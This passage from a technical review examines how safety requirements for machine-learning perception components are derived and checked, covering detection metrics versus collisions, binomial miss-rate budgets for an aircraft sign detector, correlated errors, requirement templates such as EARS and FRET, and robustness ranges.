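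CenterPoint reports more false objects than AB3DMOT but would cause a third less needless slowing, because its false objects require less braking on average. BEVFusion reports by far the fewest false objects but misses the most real ones, so the choice still depends on how developers weigh false objects against missed ones. The ranking also depends on the data, since AB3DMOT caused less than half as much needless slowing as CenterPoint on a second driving dataset, Argoverse 2.

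Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of errors were below the thresholds for critical errors. The remaining errors still include many harmless ones because the method has no information about lanes. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, but not for certifying a system.

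### Whether better scores mean safer driving

A more direct approach is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduces a measure based on this comparison. In scenes where its results differed from those of standard measures, people's judgments matched the new measure 79% of the time.

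Agreement with human judgement is weaker evidence than driving results, and in the first systematic driving test, standard measures correlated better with collisions than planner-based ones did. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and counted collisions. The correlation with collisions was 0.903 for average precision and 0.955 when closer objects had more weight. Two planner-based measures, which compared planned paths, had correlations of 0.770 and 0.653. All 16 detectors were tested with the same planner, so the result may not hold for other planners.

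Liao and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable figure for mean average precision, which had a correlation of 0.699 with collisions in their simulations. A score that also accounts for whether boxes cover the near side of objects had a correlation of 0.925. In a separate experiment, they added their distance-weighted overlap to the training of a model that detects objects and plans the car's path. The collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the standard nuScenes detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so developers selecting on that score would have chosen the model with more collisions.

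Both groups' correlations support giving more weight to nearby errors. These correlations help developers choose between detectors, but they do not establish the minimum score needed for safety. Because they average over many situations, they can also hide cases where better detection makes a decision worse.

Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, examined such cases frame by frame by doubling the image resolution of a detector and recording how a braking controller responded. The controller's error score changed in only 273 of 3,376 frames, and in about 40% of those it got worse. Across all their main tests with different controllers and data, 34% to 62% of the changes were for the worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus it had missed at the lower resolution, which improved recall. But the software placed the bus in the car's path when it was actually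 to one side, so the controller braked hard and stopped needlessly. SR3 should limit this kind of position error. Filtering was not a general remedy, since requiring objects to persist for three frames changed the share of harmful cases by at most 6.8 percentage points.

These results concern single decisions. When Cong and Luong let the simulation continue for eight seconds, the outcome agreed with the single-frame result in 57% of 70 cases, a rate not distinguishable from chance. Offline tests of complete driving models have a similar weakness. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that errors on recorded data predicted performance in simulated driving even less well than earlier studies had reported.

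Better detection can still reduce collisions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests a method for adapting existing detectors to a particular vehicle. The method improved driving for all three detectors with one planner, mainly by reducing collisions, but for only two with a second planner. Given the true positions of visible objects instead of detections, the first planner successfully completed 89.7% of the test situations and the second only 56.8%. A detection threshold that is adequate with one planner may therefore be inadequate with another, so developers who replace the planner have to justify the threshold again.

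## Setting the threshold from a failure budget

Once developers have chosen a measure, they need a threshold for it. Pai calculates one for the taxiing aircraft from a failure budget, the highest probability of a dangerous failure that the safety analysis allows for a part of the system. The result is a limit on the probability that the neural network misses a No Entry sign in a single image. To Pai's knowledge, nobody had previously derived such a limit systematically from a system's safety objectives. Readers can check every step of the calculation, and the weakest is the assumption that missing the sign in one image does not make the network more likely to miss it in the next.

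### The budget for one sign

A missing warning counts as a minor failure, and civil aviation guidance allows such failures a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) divides this allowance using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities.

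Over an average flight of four hours, the allowance is 4 in 1,000. The fault tree allocates a tenth of that, 4 in 10,000 per flight, to signs that the learned component misses. In Pai's corrected version of the tree, other branches cover hardware faults and malfunctions of the cockpit warning system. An aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight on average, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each sign. Pai states this budget per taxi operation, which is equivalent if each flight has two taxi operations with one sign each.

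Cars do not meet hazards in such countable units. *MTBF Model for AVs* therefore needs an extra step to get from a tolerable rate of vehicle failures to a tolerable rate of perception errors. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) multiplies the share of time a car spends in each of three speed ranges by the probability of a potentially dangerous situation in that range:

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.20.

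About one severe perception error in five can then lead to a vehicle failure, so the tolerable error rate is about five times the tolerable failure rate. The calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds, although a faster car has to detect objects from farther away.

### From twelve images to one

The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. Software after the network confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order. Seven misses therefore prevent a warning. If every image has the same probability of a miss, and misses are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

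P(no confirmation) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = y to i = n.

Here n is the number of images (12), p the probability of a miss in one image, i the number of misses, and y the smallest number of misses that prevents confirmation. If x is the number of detections required, y = n − x + 1, or 7 when x is 6. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. For a miss rate of 0.1, the sum is:

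| Misses | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | Remaining four terms | 0.0000002 |
| Total | | 0.0000502 |

Pai sets the maximum miss rate at 0.1. At that rate, the component would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of its budget. The failure probability reaches the full budget of 2 in 10,000 at a miss rate of about 0.124, so the requirement leaves some margin. A small increase in the miss rate would use up that margin, because the failure probability rises roughly with the seventh power of the miss rate. At a miss rate of 0.2, the component would fail to confirm 39 signs in 10,000, about 20 times the budget.

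The limit on the network also depends on the confirmation rule. The formula would allow a miss rate of only 0.083 if the software required seven detections, and 0.173 if it required five. (Pai reads slightly higher values, 0.087 and 0.177, from a graph.) Engineers could therefore relax the requirement on the network by requiring fewer detections, but the component would then also confirm more signs that do not exist. Pai's calculation does not account for these false confirmations, since it assumes that nothing on the airfield resembles a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false detections.

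The derivation produces ten requirements, several of which express the same limit in two ways:

| Requirements | Apply to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Whole component | Fails to confirm fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, so confirms at least 99.98% |
| 3 and 4 | Software after the network | Confirms a sign after 6 detections in 12 images; rejects it after 7 misses |
| 5 and 6 | Network | Misses a sign in at most 10% of images, so detects it in at least 90% |
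| 7 | Network | Misses at most 0.187 of the images in a set of 12 |
| 8 | Network | Has a true miss rate, over all images it could receive in service, of at most 0.124 |
| 9 and 10 | Network on test data | Misses at most 10%, so has a recall of at least 90% |

The gap between 0.1 in tests and 0.124 in service allows for some loss of performance on new images. Pai also uses this gap to calculate the number of test images.

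Requirement 7 is harder to justify. Its limit is the expected number of misses in 12 images plus one standard deviation, divided by 12:

(1.2 + 1.04) / 12 = 0.187.

If the limit applies to every set of 12 images, it allows at most two misses per set. A network with independent misses and a miss rate of 0.1 would then violate Requirement 7 on about 11% of approaches, while staying well within the failure budget. If the limit applies to the average over many approaches, it is looser than Requirement 5 and is therefore redundant.

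### The earlier values

Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections. With those values, eight misses prevent confirmation, and the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.02 in 10,000. This is almost exactly the budget per flight, but Pai halves that budget to get the budget for one sign, so the probability is about twice what one sign is allowed.

The match suggests that Dmitriev and colleagues chose the miss rate to meet the undivided budget. If so, an aircraft that meets two signs per flight would use twice its budget. But the match could be a coincidence, because according to Pai they used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial best when events are rare and trials are many. Here there are only twelve trials and the miss rate is 0.19. A simple Poisson calculation gives a probability of 25 in 10,000 for eight or more misses,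 which matches neither budget. Pai considers the justification for their values weak and reports that they acknowledged the binomial as more precise.

With five detections and a budget of 2 in 10,000, the miss rate would have to fall from 0.19 to 0.173. Pai's stricter figure of 0.124 is therefore partly due to the extra detection the software requires.

### Whether a deterministic model has a failure probability

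The formula treats each image like the toss of a biased coin, but a trained network is deterministic and always gives the same answer for the same image. Safety engineers normally assign probabilities in a fault tree only to hardware failures, because parts wear out or break at unpredictable times. They treat a programming error as either present or absent, and control it by requiring a more rigorous development process. By that convention, a missed sign resembles a programming error and should have no probability in the tree.

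Pai replies that the randomness comes from the images. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x), summed over all possible images x,

where P(x) is how often image x occurs in service and 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Suppose a network misses every sign with the sun directly behind it and finds all the others. If 3% of images show a sign against the sun, its failure probability is 3%. At an airport whose taxiways face the sunset, the same network might have a failure probability of 8%. The number therefore describes a network in a particular environment, and it changes when the environment does.

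*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) defends this use of probability by comparing a model to hardware, which also fails more often at some temperatures than at others. The comparison works for one image picked at random from service, but it is less convincing for a series of images. Twelve hot circuit boards will usually fail at different times, whereas a network that gets one of 12 nearly identical images wrong will probably make the same mistake on the rest.

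Specialists have not settled how to relate probability in machine learning to safety analysis. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists probabilistic assessment as its first main challenge, because safety engineering and machine learning often define the same terms differently. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asked for performance measures that give a conservative estimate of failure probability, and for an analysis of how later processing changes it. EASA acknowledged in a footnote that relating the two fields' uses of probability is challenging and needs further investigation. EASA (2026) has since released a new version for comment.

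Pai's definition is sound for a single image if developers know how often each kind of image occurs. The binomial formula also requires the images to be independent, because it multiplies these probabilities as if the 12 images came from 12 unrelated approaches.

### When misses come together

The aircraft takes 12 images in the 1.2 seconds available and moves only a metre and a half between one image and the next. All 12 show the same sign in the same light, through the same dirt on the lens, so an error on one image is likely to recur on the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) predicts a similar effect in cars, where a system that overestimates a distance at one moment will tend to do so at the next.

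The average miss rate does not reveal this clustering. In each of the following invented cases, the network misses 10% of images and so just meets Requirement 5:

| Pattern of misses | Signs not confirmed, per 10,000 | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same miss rate on every approach | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Miss rate varies between approaches, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points | 1.8 | 0.9 |
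| Miss rate varies between approaches, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points | 81 | 41 |
| 1% of signs are never detected; the others are missed in 9.1% of images | 100 | 50 |
| 10% of approaches are in poor light, with 40% of images missed; otherwise 6.7% | 158 | 79 |
| All 12 images fail together on 10% of approaches | 1,000 | 500 |

The rows with a standard deviation assume that miss rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. They correspond to correlations of 0.01 and 0.1 between misses in any two images of the same approach. A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all the margin that Pai gained by choosing a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.124, and a correlation of 0.1, which most statisticians would call weak, puts the component far over budget.

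*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reaches a similar result for detectors that back each other up. The correlation between their failures must be as small as each detector's own failure probability for redundancy to reduce the necessary testing about as much as it would if the detectors failed independently.

Undetectable signs are especially hard to reveal by testing single images. If the network missed each of the other signs in 10% of images, the budget would allow about 1.5 undetectable signs in 10,000. These would raise the average miss rate from 10% to about 10.01%, which is too small a change for any practical test of the average to reveal.

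A limit on the miss rate could guarantee that the budget is met without any assumption about clustering, but it would have to be very strict. An approach contains 12p misses on average, and every failed approach contains at least seven, so the failure probability cannot exceed 12p / 7. With a miss rate of 0.1, the worst case is 17%. This is higher than when all 12 images fail together, because seven misses are enough to prevent a warning, so the same number of misses can cause more failures. Keeping the worst case within 2 in 10,000 would require a miss rate of about 0.00012, roughly a thousand times lower than 0.124.

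How much damage a false assumption of independence does also depends on how the system uses its observations. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) models errors in robot perception with a hidden event that corrupts several observations at once, much as a sign that the network can never detect would. When a method wrongly assumed independence but kept a set of possible answers, the set included the true answer in 84% to 98% of cases, though it could be 4.6 times larger than necessary. Choosing the single most likely answer worked in as few as 3.8% of cases under heavy corruption. The aircraft's software doesn't keep a set of possible answers, since it either confirms the sign or doesn't.

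### What the figure for one image is worth

Pai accepts that the images, and therefore the network's responses, are not independent, but replies that independence is assumed only to set the requirements and that engineers may not rely on it when verifying them. Pai says the requirements meet the budget because they are calculated from it. Engineers must test the component on realistic, correlated sequences of images against all ten requirements, including the limit of 2 failures in 10,000 signs. If 1% of signs were undetectable to the network, it would pass the test on single images, but the component would fail Requirement 1.

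This answers the objection that the method would let an unsafe component through. But Requirement 1 protects against that, and would do so whatever limit Pai had chosen for single images. The claim "by construction" holds for the miss rate of 0.1 only if misses are independent.

Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that consistently fails. On this view, requirements based on random misses describe the worst behaviour that is still tolerable. But among networks with an average miss rate of 0.1, independent misses at a constant rate are a favourable case. If misses are independent within each approach but the rate varies between approaches, the failure probability is always higher than 5 in 100,000.

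A miss rate of 0.1 is also not strictly necessary. A network that missed exactly every third image would have a miss rate of 0.33, more than three times the limit, yet it would detect each sign in eight images out of 12 and confirm every sign. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a milder version of this effect in simulated driving, where the share of runs without a collision stopped rising once the car detected the vehicle ahead about 75% of the time. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap between detections was short enough.

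The figure for one image is still useful during development because it gives the people training the network a target before the rest of the component exists and lets them reject weak candidates with little effort. A network that misses 30% of images at random would leave almost 4% of signs unconfirmed, and clustering is likely to make that worse. Acceptance evidence, though, has to come from complete approaches to many different signs, with each approach counted as one success or failure. Thousands of images of a few signs cannot replace those approaches. Assumptions about dependence matter in that analysis too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures significantly affect how much confidence a series of tests can justify.

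Engineers could also replace the single binomial formula with something closer to the real pattern of errors. *The missing link* (2021) starts from the same mismatch. A perception component works on single frames, but a hazard may need a sequence of errors. For example, a car may turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle after repeatedly misplacing it and misjudging its speed. The proposed safety case breaks each dangerous sequence into patterns of single-frame errors and gives a formula linking their probabilities to that of the sequence. Engineers could use different formulas for different conditions, such as clear weather and fog, but they would need evidence for each one, which takes more work than assuming independence.

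### Later work

Pai's derivation has influenced a joint aviation committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) includes Pai among the committee members who explain system considerations. The committee plans to publish its standard at the end of 2026, according to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-related systems.

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo, examines a model that predicts a helicopter's change of position over ten seconds to help pilots line up with a runway. The thesis includes the same binomial formula for errors within a time window, along with formulas for a single error and for a run of consecutive errors, but leaves them all out of its main method because they depend on strong assumptions, such as independent events. It lists correlation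 over time as an uncertainty that engineers need to analyse.

Dalla Corte instead limits the share of predictions whose error exceeds a safety threshold. The limit is 10% where the worst failure is minor and 5% where it is major. Dalla Corte subtracts a margin from both limits to allow for poorer performance on new data. The 10% figure is the same as Pai's limit, but Dalla Corte chose it as ambitious yet achievable and did not calculate it from a failure budget.

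The thesis adds a limit for the conditions in which the model performs worst, such as poor visibility at night. If the worst failure is minor, at most 15% of predictions in those conditions may exceed the threshold. A similar rule for the aircraft would reject the network that misses 40% of images in poor light, provided that the developers had analysed poor light separately. It would not catch the 1% of signs that the network never detects if those signs were spread evenly across all conditions. Assuming independent misses, a network that met the 15% limit would still leave 6.7 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed in its worst conditions. That is more than three times Pai's budget, so engineers would also have to show that aircraft seldom taxi in those conditions.

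## Wording requirements so that they can be traced and tested

A limit such as "misses at most 10% of images" is incomplete. A tester also needs to know which images count, whether the limit applies to each approach or only on average, and how much evidence is enough. In the crossing example, the limit of 1 missed frame in 5 did not specify the second of these.

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a fixed sentence structure for requirements on learned components. They apply it to a camera system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, and call this the first detailed case study of its kind. The paper gives enough numbers for readers to check most of the derivation, and several steps do not hold as written.

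### Sentence templates

Engineers have long used templates to make written requirements less ambiguous. *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)* (2009) provides five templates, which were first tried on requirements for aircraft engine controls. A typical one has the form "when this happens, the system shall do that". Shahbeigi and colleagues write such a requirement for their lane detector: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output the detected lane positions to the lane tracker, the software that estimates where the car is in its lane. This requirement is clear but sets no limit on position error, so a detector that placed every marking a metre too far left would satisfy it.

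FRET, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, is stricter. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes up to six fields for each requirement: operating mode, triggering condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The response is a statement that is either true or false at each moment, such as "the autopilot is engaged". FRET translates the requirement into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must be true and when, so that other software can check a design against it.

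A requirement on a learned component also has to state how wrong it may be, how often and for how long. Shahbeigi and colleagues add elements for this to the FRET structure. The examples here are illustrative:

| Element | Example for a lane detector | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Context | On a dry highway in sunshine | Developers can choose the easiest conditions for the test |
| Measure | Sideways error in the position of a marking | Two teams can test different things |
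| Threshold | 0.66 metres | Nobody can tell a pass from a failure |
| Number of consecutive inputs | Exceeded in no more than 143 images in a row | Scattered errors count the same as a long run |
| Allowed failure probability | 6 in 10 billion | Read literally, one failure breaks the requirement |
| Confidence | 95% | A short, lucky test can count as proof |

The last element, confidence, needs a better definition. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often the condition must hold, for example at least 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement, including its failure probability. The first meaning is a frequency, and 90% would make little sense beside a failure probability of 6 in 10 billion. The second is about how strongly the evidence supports the claim. They leave the details to a later paper.

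They also describe FRET as a template for deterministic components, but that description soon became out of date. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, December 2025) added a probability field. The team could then express 334 of the 391 requirements it had collected from research papers, a public repository and an aircraft company. One requires a detector to report anything intruding on the runway within 10 time steps, with a probability above 0.9999. The extended FRET can therefore express most of the elements in the table, though it has no field for confidence. Other recent templates for learned components are simpler. The one in *RBT4DNN* (2025), "If precondition, then the LC [learned component] shall postcondition", has no slot for an error rate.

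The position of the probability in a requirement changes what the requirement means. Suppose something intrudes on the runway during 1% of landings, and the required probability is 99%. If the 99% applies to the whole sentence "if there is an intrusion, the detector reports it", a detector that never reports an intrusion meets the requirement, because the sentence is true of every landing without an intrusion. Mavridou and colleagues avoid this by placing the probability after the condition, so that it applies only when an intrusion has occurred.

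FRET's formula also differs from recall because it requires the stated probability at every moment when the condition holds, whereas recall is an average over test images. A detector that finds 99.5% of intrusions by day and 90% at dusk might average 99%, but it would fail a 99% requirement in any model of the system in which dusk is a separate state.

A template can't ensure that the numbers in a requirement are right. In one of the published runway requirements, the plain-English version specifies a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the formal version specifies more than 0.9999. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours over several months with the company's experts, confirming that 21 formal requirements meant what the company intended.

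### The lane-centring case

In the case study, a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. A learned model detects lane markings in the camera image, the tracker estimates the car's sideways position from them, and a controller steers. The requirements have four levels:

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
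| Perception | Let the error in sideways position exceed 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour; extrapolate markings from earlier frames for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Keep to the same 0.66 m tolerance; exclude debris and paint fragments, using a length threshold of 30 cm; detect safety-critical markings reliably; go fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
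| ML model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared error of detected markings below "0.66 m" |

The first step is plausible but incomplete. A centred car has 0.95 metres of room on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. Shahbeigi and colleagues attribute the 0.66-metre figure to a calculation of the safe drivable area, which they do not show. They allocate 47% of the vehicle's failure budget to perception, using published failure rates for components of self-driving cars. This allocation works if the rest of the vehicle can stay within the remaining 53%.

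The frame counts are meaningful only with a frame rate. Since 94 frames correspond to 0.94 seconds, the camera must take 100 images a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds and the car travels 44 metres. If someone later fitted a camera that takes 30 images a second, 143 frames would last 4.8 seconds and the car would travel 148 metres, whereas a limit in seconds would still allow the same time and distance.

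The perception requirement also doesn't limit the size of the error. A two-metre error that lasted 142 frames would comply, and so would a series of such errors separated by single good frames. Engineers could fix both problems by adding a maximum error and a limit on the total number of bad frames in, say, five seconds.

### The limit on frames without a detection

From the 94-frame rule, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a limit on the model: it may report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames. They do not print the calculation, but this one reproduces the figure:

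0.798⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The arithmetic is right if 6 in 10 billion is the allowed probability and each frame is independent of the one before. Neighbouring frames are not independent, as in Pai's aircraft example. At 112 km/h, 94 frames cover 29 metres of road. One 30-metre stretch of worn paint in an hour's drive could break the 94-frame rule while adding only 0.03 percentage points to the share of frames without a detection, so checking that share against the 79.8% limit would not reveal the violation.

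The formula has a second problem even if the frames are independent. It gives the probability that one particular set of 94 frames contains no detection, but an hour of driving has 360,000 frames, and a run of 94 without a detection could begin at almost any of them. At the limit of 0.798, the car would have about 4 such runs in 100,000 hours. If the allowance of 6 in 10 billion is hourly, like the budgets above it, the limit should be about 0.705.

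The limit also includes frames with no marking. Counting them is sensible, because the tracker has nothing to track there either. But their number depends on the road, so better training cannot reduce it. Part of this requirement therefore belongs in the description of where the car may drive.

### From 0.973 to 0.889

Shahbeigi and colleagues do allow for correlation in wrong outputs (false positives and false negatives together). They first set aside errors that always recur on certain inputs. They argue that developers cannot control these errors through probabilities and so must eliminate them, repeating the safety process if validation finds any reproducible failure. For the remaining errors, they assume a growth factor of 1.05 and require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 in 10 billion. This gives a maximum error rate of 0.027, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973.

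The paper does not give the formula. Simply multiplying the error rate by 1.05 for each of the 143 frames would lead to a limit below one in a trillion. The published figure appears if the probability of an error grows by 5% from each frame to the next and all 143 probabilities are multiplied together:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives P = 0.027.

If this is the formula they used, it gives a "probability" of error greater than 1 from the 76th frame onwards, reaching about 28 by the last frame. Capping every value at 1 would allow an error rate of 0.24, so an accuracy of 0.76 would be enough. The impossible probabilities make 0.973 look cautious. Neither figure is a sound basis for a requirement, because the factor of 1.05 is an assumption, not a measurement of how errors persist on real roads.

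Shahbeigi and colleagues then choose 0.889 instead of 0.973, which raises the permitted share of wrong frames from 2.7% to 11.1%. They say they balanced the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations" and offline validation results, but they give no calculation connecting these to 0.889. To justify the change, they would have to name the mitigations and show that, together, these correct about three-quarters of the model's errors. They would also have to avoid counting any mitigation twice, since the perception requirements already rely on extrapolation from earlier frames. If they used the validation results to set the threshold at what existing models achieved, it may be lower than safety requires.

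### Recall, precision and position

To derive recall and precision, Shahbeigi and colleagues return to the stricter limit of 0.027 and combine it with the limit of 0.798. These two limits alone imply a recall of at least 0.88 and a precision of at least 0.87. By exploring valid combinations of errors, they arrive at a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, but they do not say which combination they selected or why.

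The thresholds are stricter, but they do not guarantee the error-rate limit of 0.027 from which they were derived. On a road where almost every frame contains a marking, a model with a recall of 0.910 misses about 9% of them, so its error rate is more than three times the limit. The two thresholds guarantee the limit only if markings are present in fewer than about 29% of frames, which would be unusual on a highway. They also make the accuracy requirement redundant, since any model that meets both has an accuracy above 0.905.

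The position requirement limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but mean squared error is measured in square metres, so the limit has two possible meanings. If it is a root mean squared error of 0.66 metres, a typical error may be up to 0.66 metres. If it is a mean squared error of 0.66 square metres, a typical error may be up to 0.81 metres, which exceeds the tolerance that the requirement is supposed to protect.

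Under both readings, averaging can let a model pass despite long runs of large errors. Suppose a model misplaces markings by 0.2 metres in 90% of frames and by 1.5 metres in the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.26 square metres and the root is 0.51 metres, so it passes either way. If the bad frames came in runs of 150, the car would break the perception requirement each time. A requirement that limited how many frames in a row may have an error above 0.66 metres would match the perception requirement.

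The component also receives the perception level's full tolerance of 0.66 metres. This leaves no allowance for errors in the tracker, which calculates the car's position from the detected markings.

### What a trace link establishes

Shahbeigi and colleagues include a table that links each requirement on the model to one on the component, and to the paragraph that justifies the step. Every link is there, including the one for 0.889. A trace link shows where a number came from, but whether the number is right depends on the calculation and the assumptions at each step. The links are still valuable because they show a reviewer where to look. In the crossing example, the 25 metres are unexplained, so nobody can tell whether they are a margin or a mistake.

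Shahbeigi and Hawkins had made the same distinction in their survey. They criticise an earlier method for relating six kinds of system model in a matrix without giving reasons for the relationships. They recommend satisfaction arguments, which explain how the design and the lower-level requirements together meet the higher-level requirement.

Some templates provide space for such reasons. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) tried three templates on 20 published descriptions of models and data sets. EARS and a similar template captured much of the relevant information. Only Volere, a longer form with fields for rationale, acceptance criteria and assumptions, captured the implementation details that engineers need to fit a model into a larger system. For data, *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025)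 draws on a template that links every data requirement to a system-level goal. Someone still has to review the rationale, because a completed field can contain a poor reason.

Some of the gaps in the lane-centring case are due to lack of space. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations, the higher-level requirements, the comparison with FRET, the treatment of confidence and unbalanced data, and the definition of the partial operational domains that give each requirement its context for follow-up papers. They also plan to derive data requirements and to turn their justifications into reusable argument patterns. None of these papers seems to have appeared by December 2026. A full derivation might explain the figure of 0.889, but it would also have to replace the growth model and correct the position requirement.

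*The missing link* sets a stricter rule for the steps between levels. It criticises a safety-case template whose examples claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no argument for how the second figure affects the first. The paper proposes using formulas to link the probability limits at every level, and generalising from test results only at the lowest. Under that rule, the step from 0.973 to 0.889 would need an explicit term for the share of errors that the mitigations correct, and engineers would have to measure that share.

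## Stating which conditions the model must withstand

A detector that finds 95% of stop signs on clear days may find far fewer in fog. A robustness requirement states the conditions under which a performance threshold must hold. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no agreed formal definition of robustness and noted that existing work often covers only image noise or deliberate attacks on the model.

Published requirements differ in how specific they are. For the pedestrian crossing, RQ2 by Gauerhof and colleagues covers every situation the car may meet within its operational design domain (ODD), but nobody can test it until someone lists those situations. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list the conditions, so testers can check each one, but the list includes only conditions that somebody thought of.

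### From a list of variations to a requirement

Engineers who follow AMLAS first list the ways in which inputs can vary. Some variation belongs to the domain itself, such as the age, size and pose of pedestrians. Some comes from the environment, such as rain or low sun, and some from failing equipment, such as a scratched lens. The engineers keep the features that affect the model's output and ask domain experts what range of each the system is likely to meet. They then require the performance threshold throughout those ranges. For the stop-sign detector, the result is:

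| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

Under the robustness requirement, MLR2, the detector must satisfy MLR1 (a mean average precision of at least 0.90) over all the features and ranges in this table.

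The ranges need physical definitions before anyone can test them. If "high" fog includes a visibility of 50 metres, no camera-based detector can detect a sign at the 80 metres that SR1 requires. Engineers would then have to exclude such fog from the ODD or make the car drive slowly enough in it that a detection distance of less than 80 metres is sufficient.

MLR2 also doesn't specify whether the features vary one at a time, which gives 16 settings, or in every combination, which gives 1,728. Paterson and colleagues describe varying each feature within its bounds, but would also test some difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

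The table has no row for snow or for a dirty or worn camera, although Paterson and colleagues mention sensor noise as a source of variation. They present the table as an example and say a safety argument would have to justify why its features are sufficient.

### Measuring what people can see

Ranges based on expert judgement are hard for a reviewer to check. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring them instead, on the principle that a change in an image should not affect a model's decision if it does not affect a person's.

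They first needed a common scale, because the same increase in brightness can spoil a bright photograph and improve a dark one. Their measure of visual change runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 if people can't notice the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus the image's visual information fidelity, an existing measure of how much of the original's visual information survives.

About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight kinds of change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and collected five answers per photograph, or 80,000 answers in total. They sorted the altered photographs by visual change and looked for the level at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. This gave two limits for each kind of change, for example:

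| Change | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Up to the first limit, a model must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Up to the second, it must give the same answer as for the original about as often as it does after the slightest alterations. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. When images were compressed, one model ranked second of seven for correct answers but last for keeping its answers unchanged.

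None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because of how the test works. To pass, a model's accuracy on changed images must exceed its accuracy on the originals by 1.645 standard deviations. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had an accuracy of 99.53% on original photographs and 99.08% on noisy ones. With a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points, it would have needed an impossible 100.5% to pass. The evidence is clearer for models tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, where accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 14 kinds of change, found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown.

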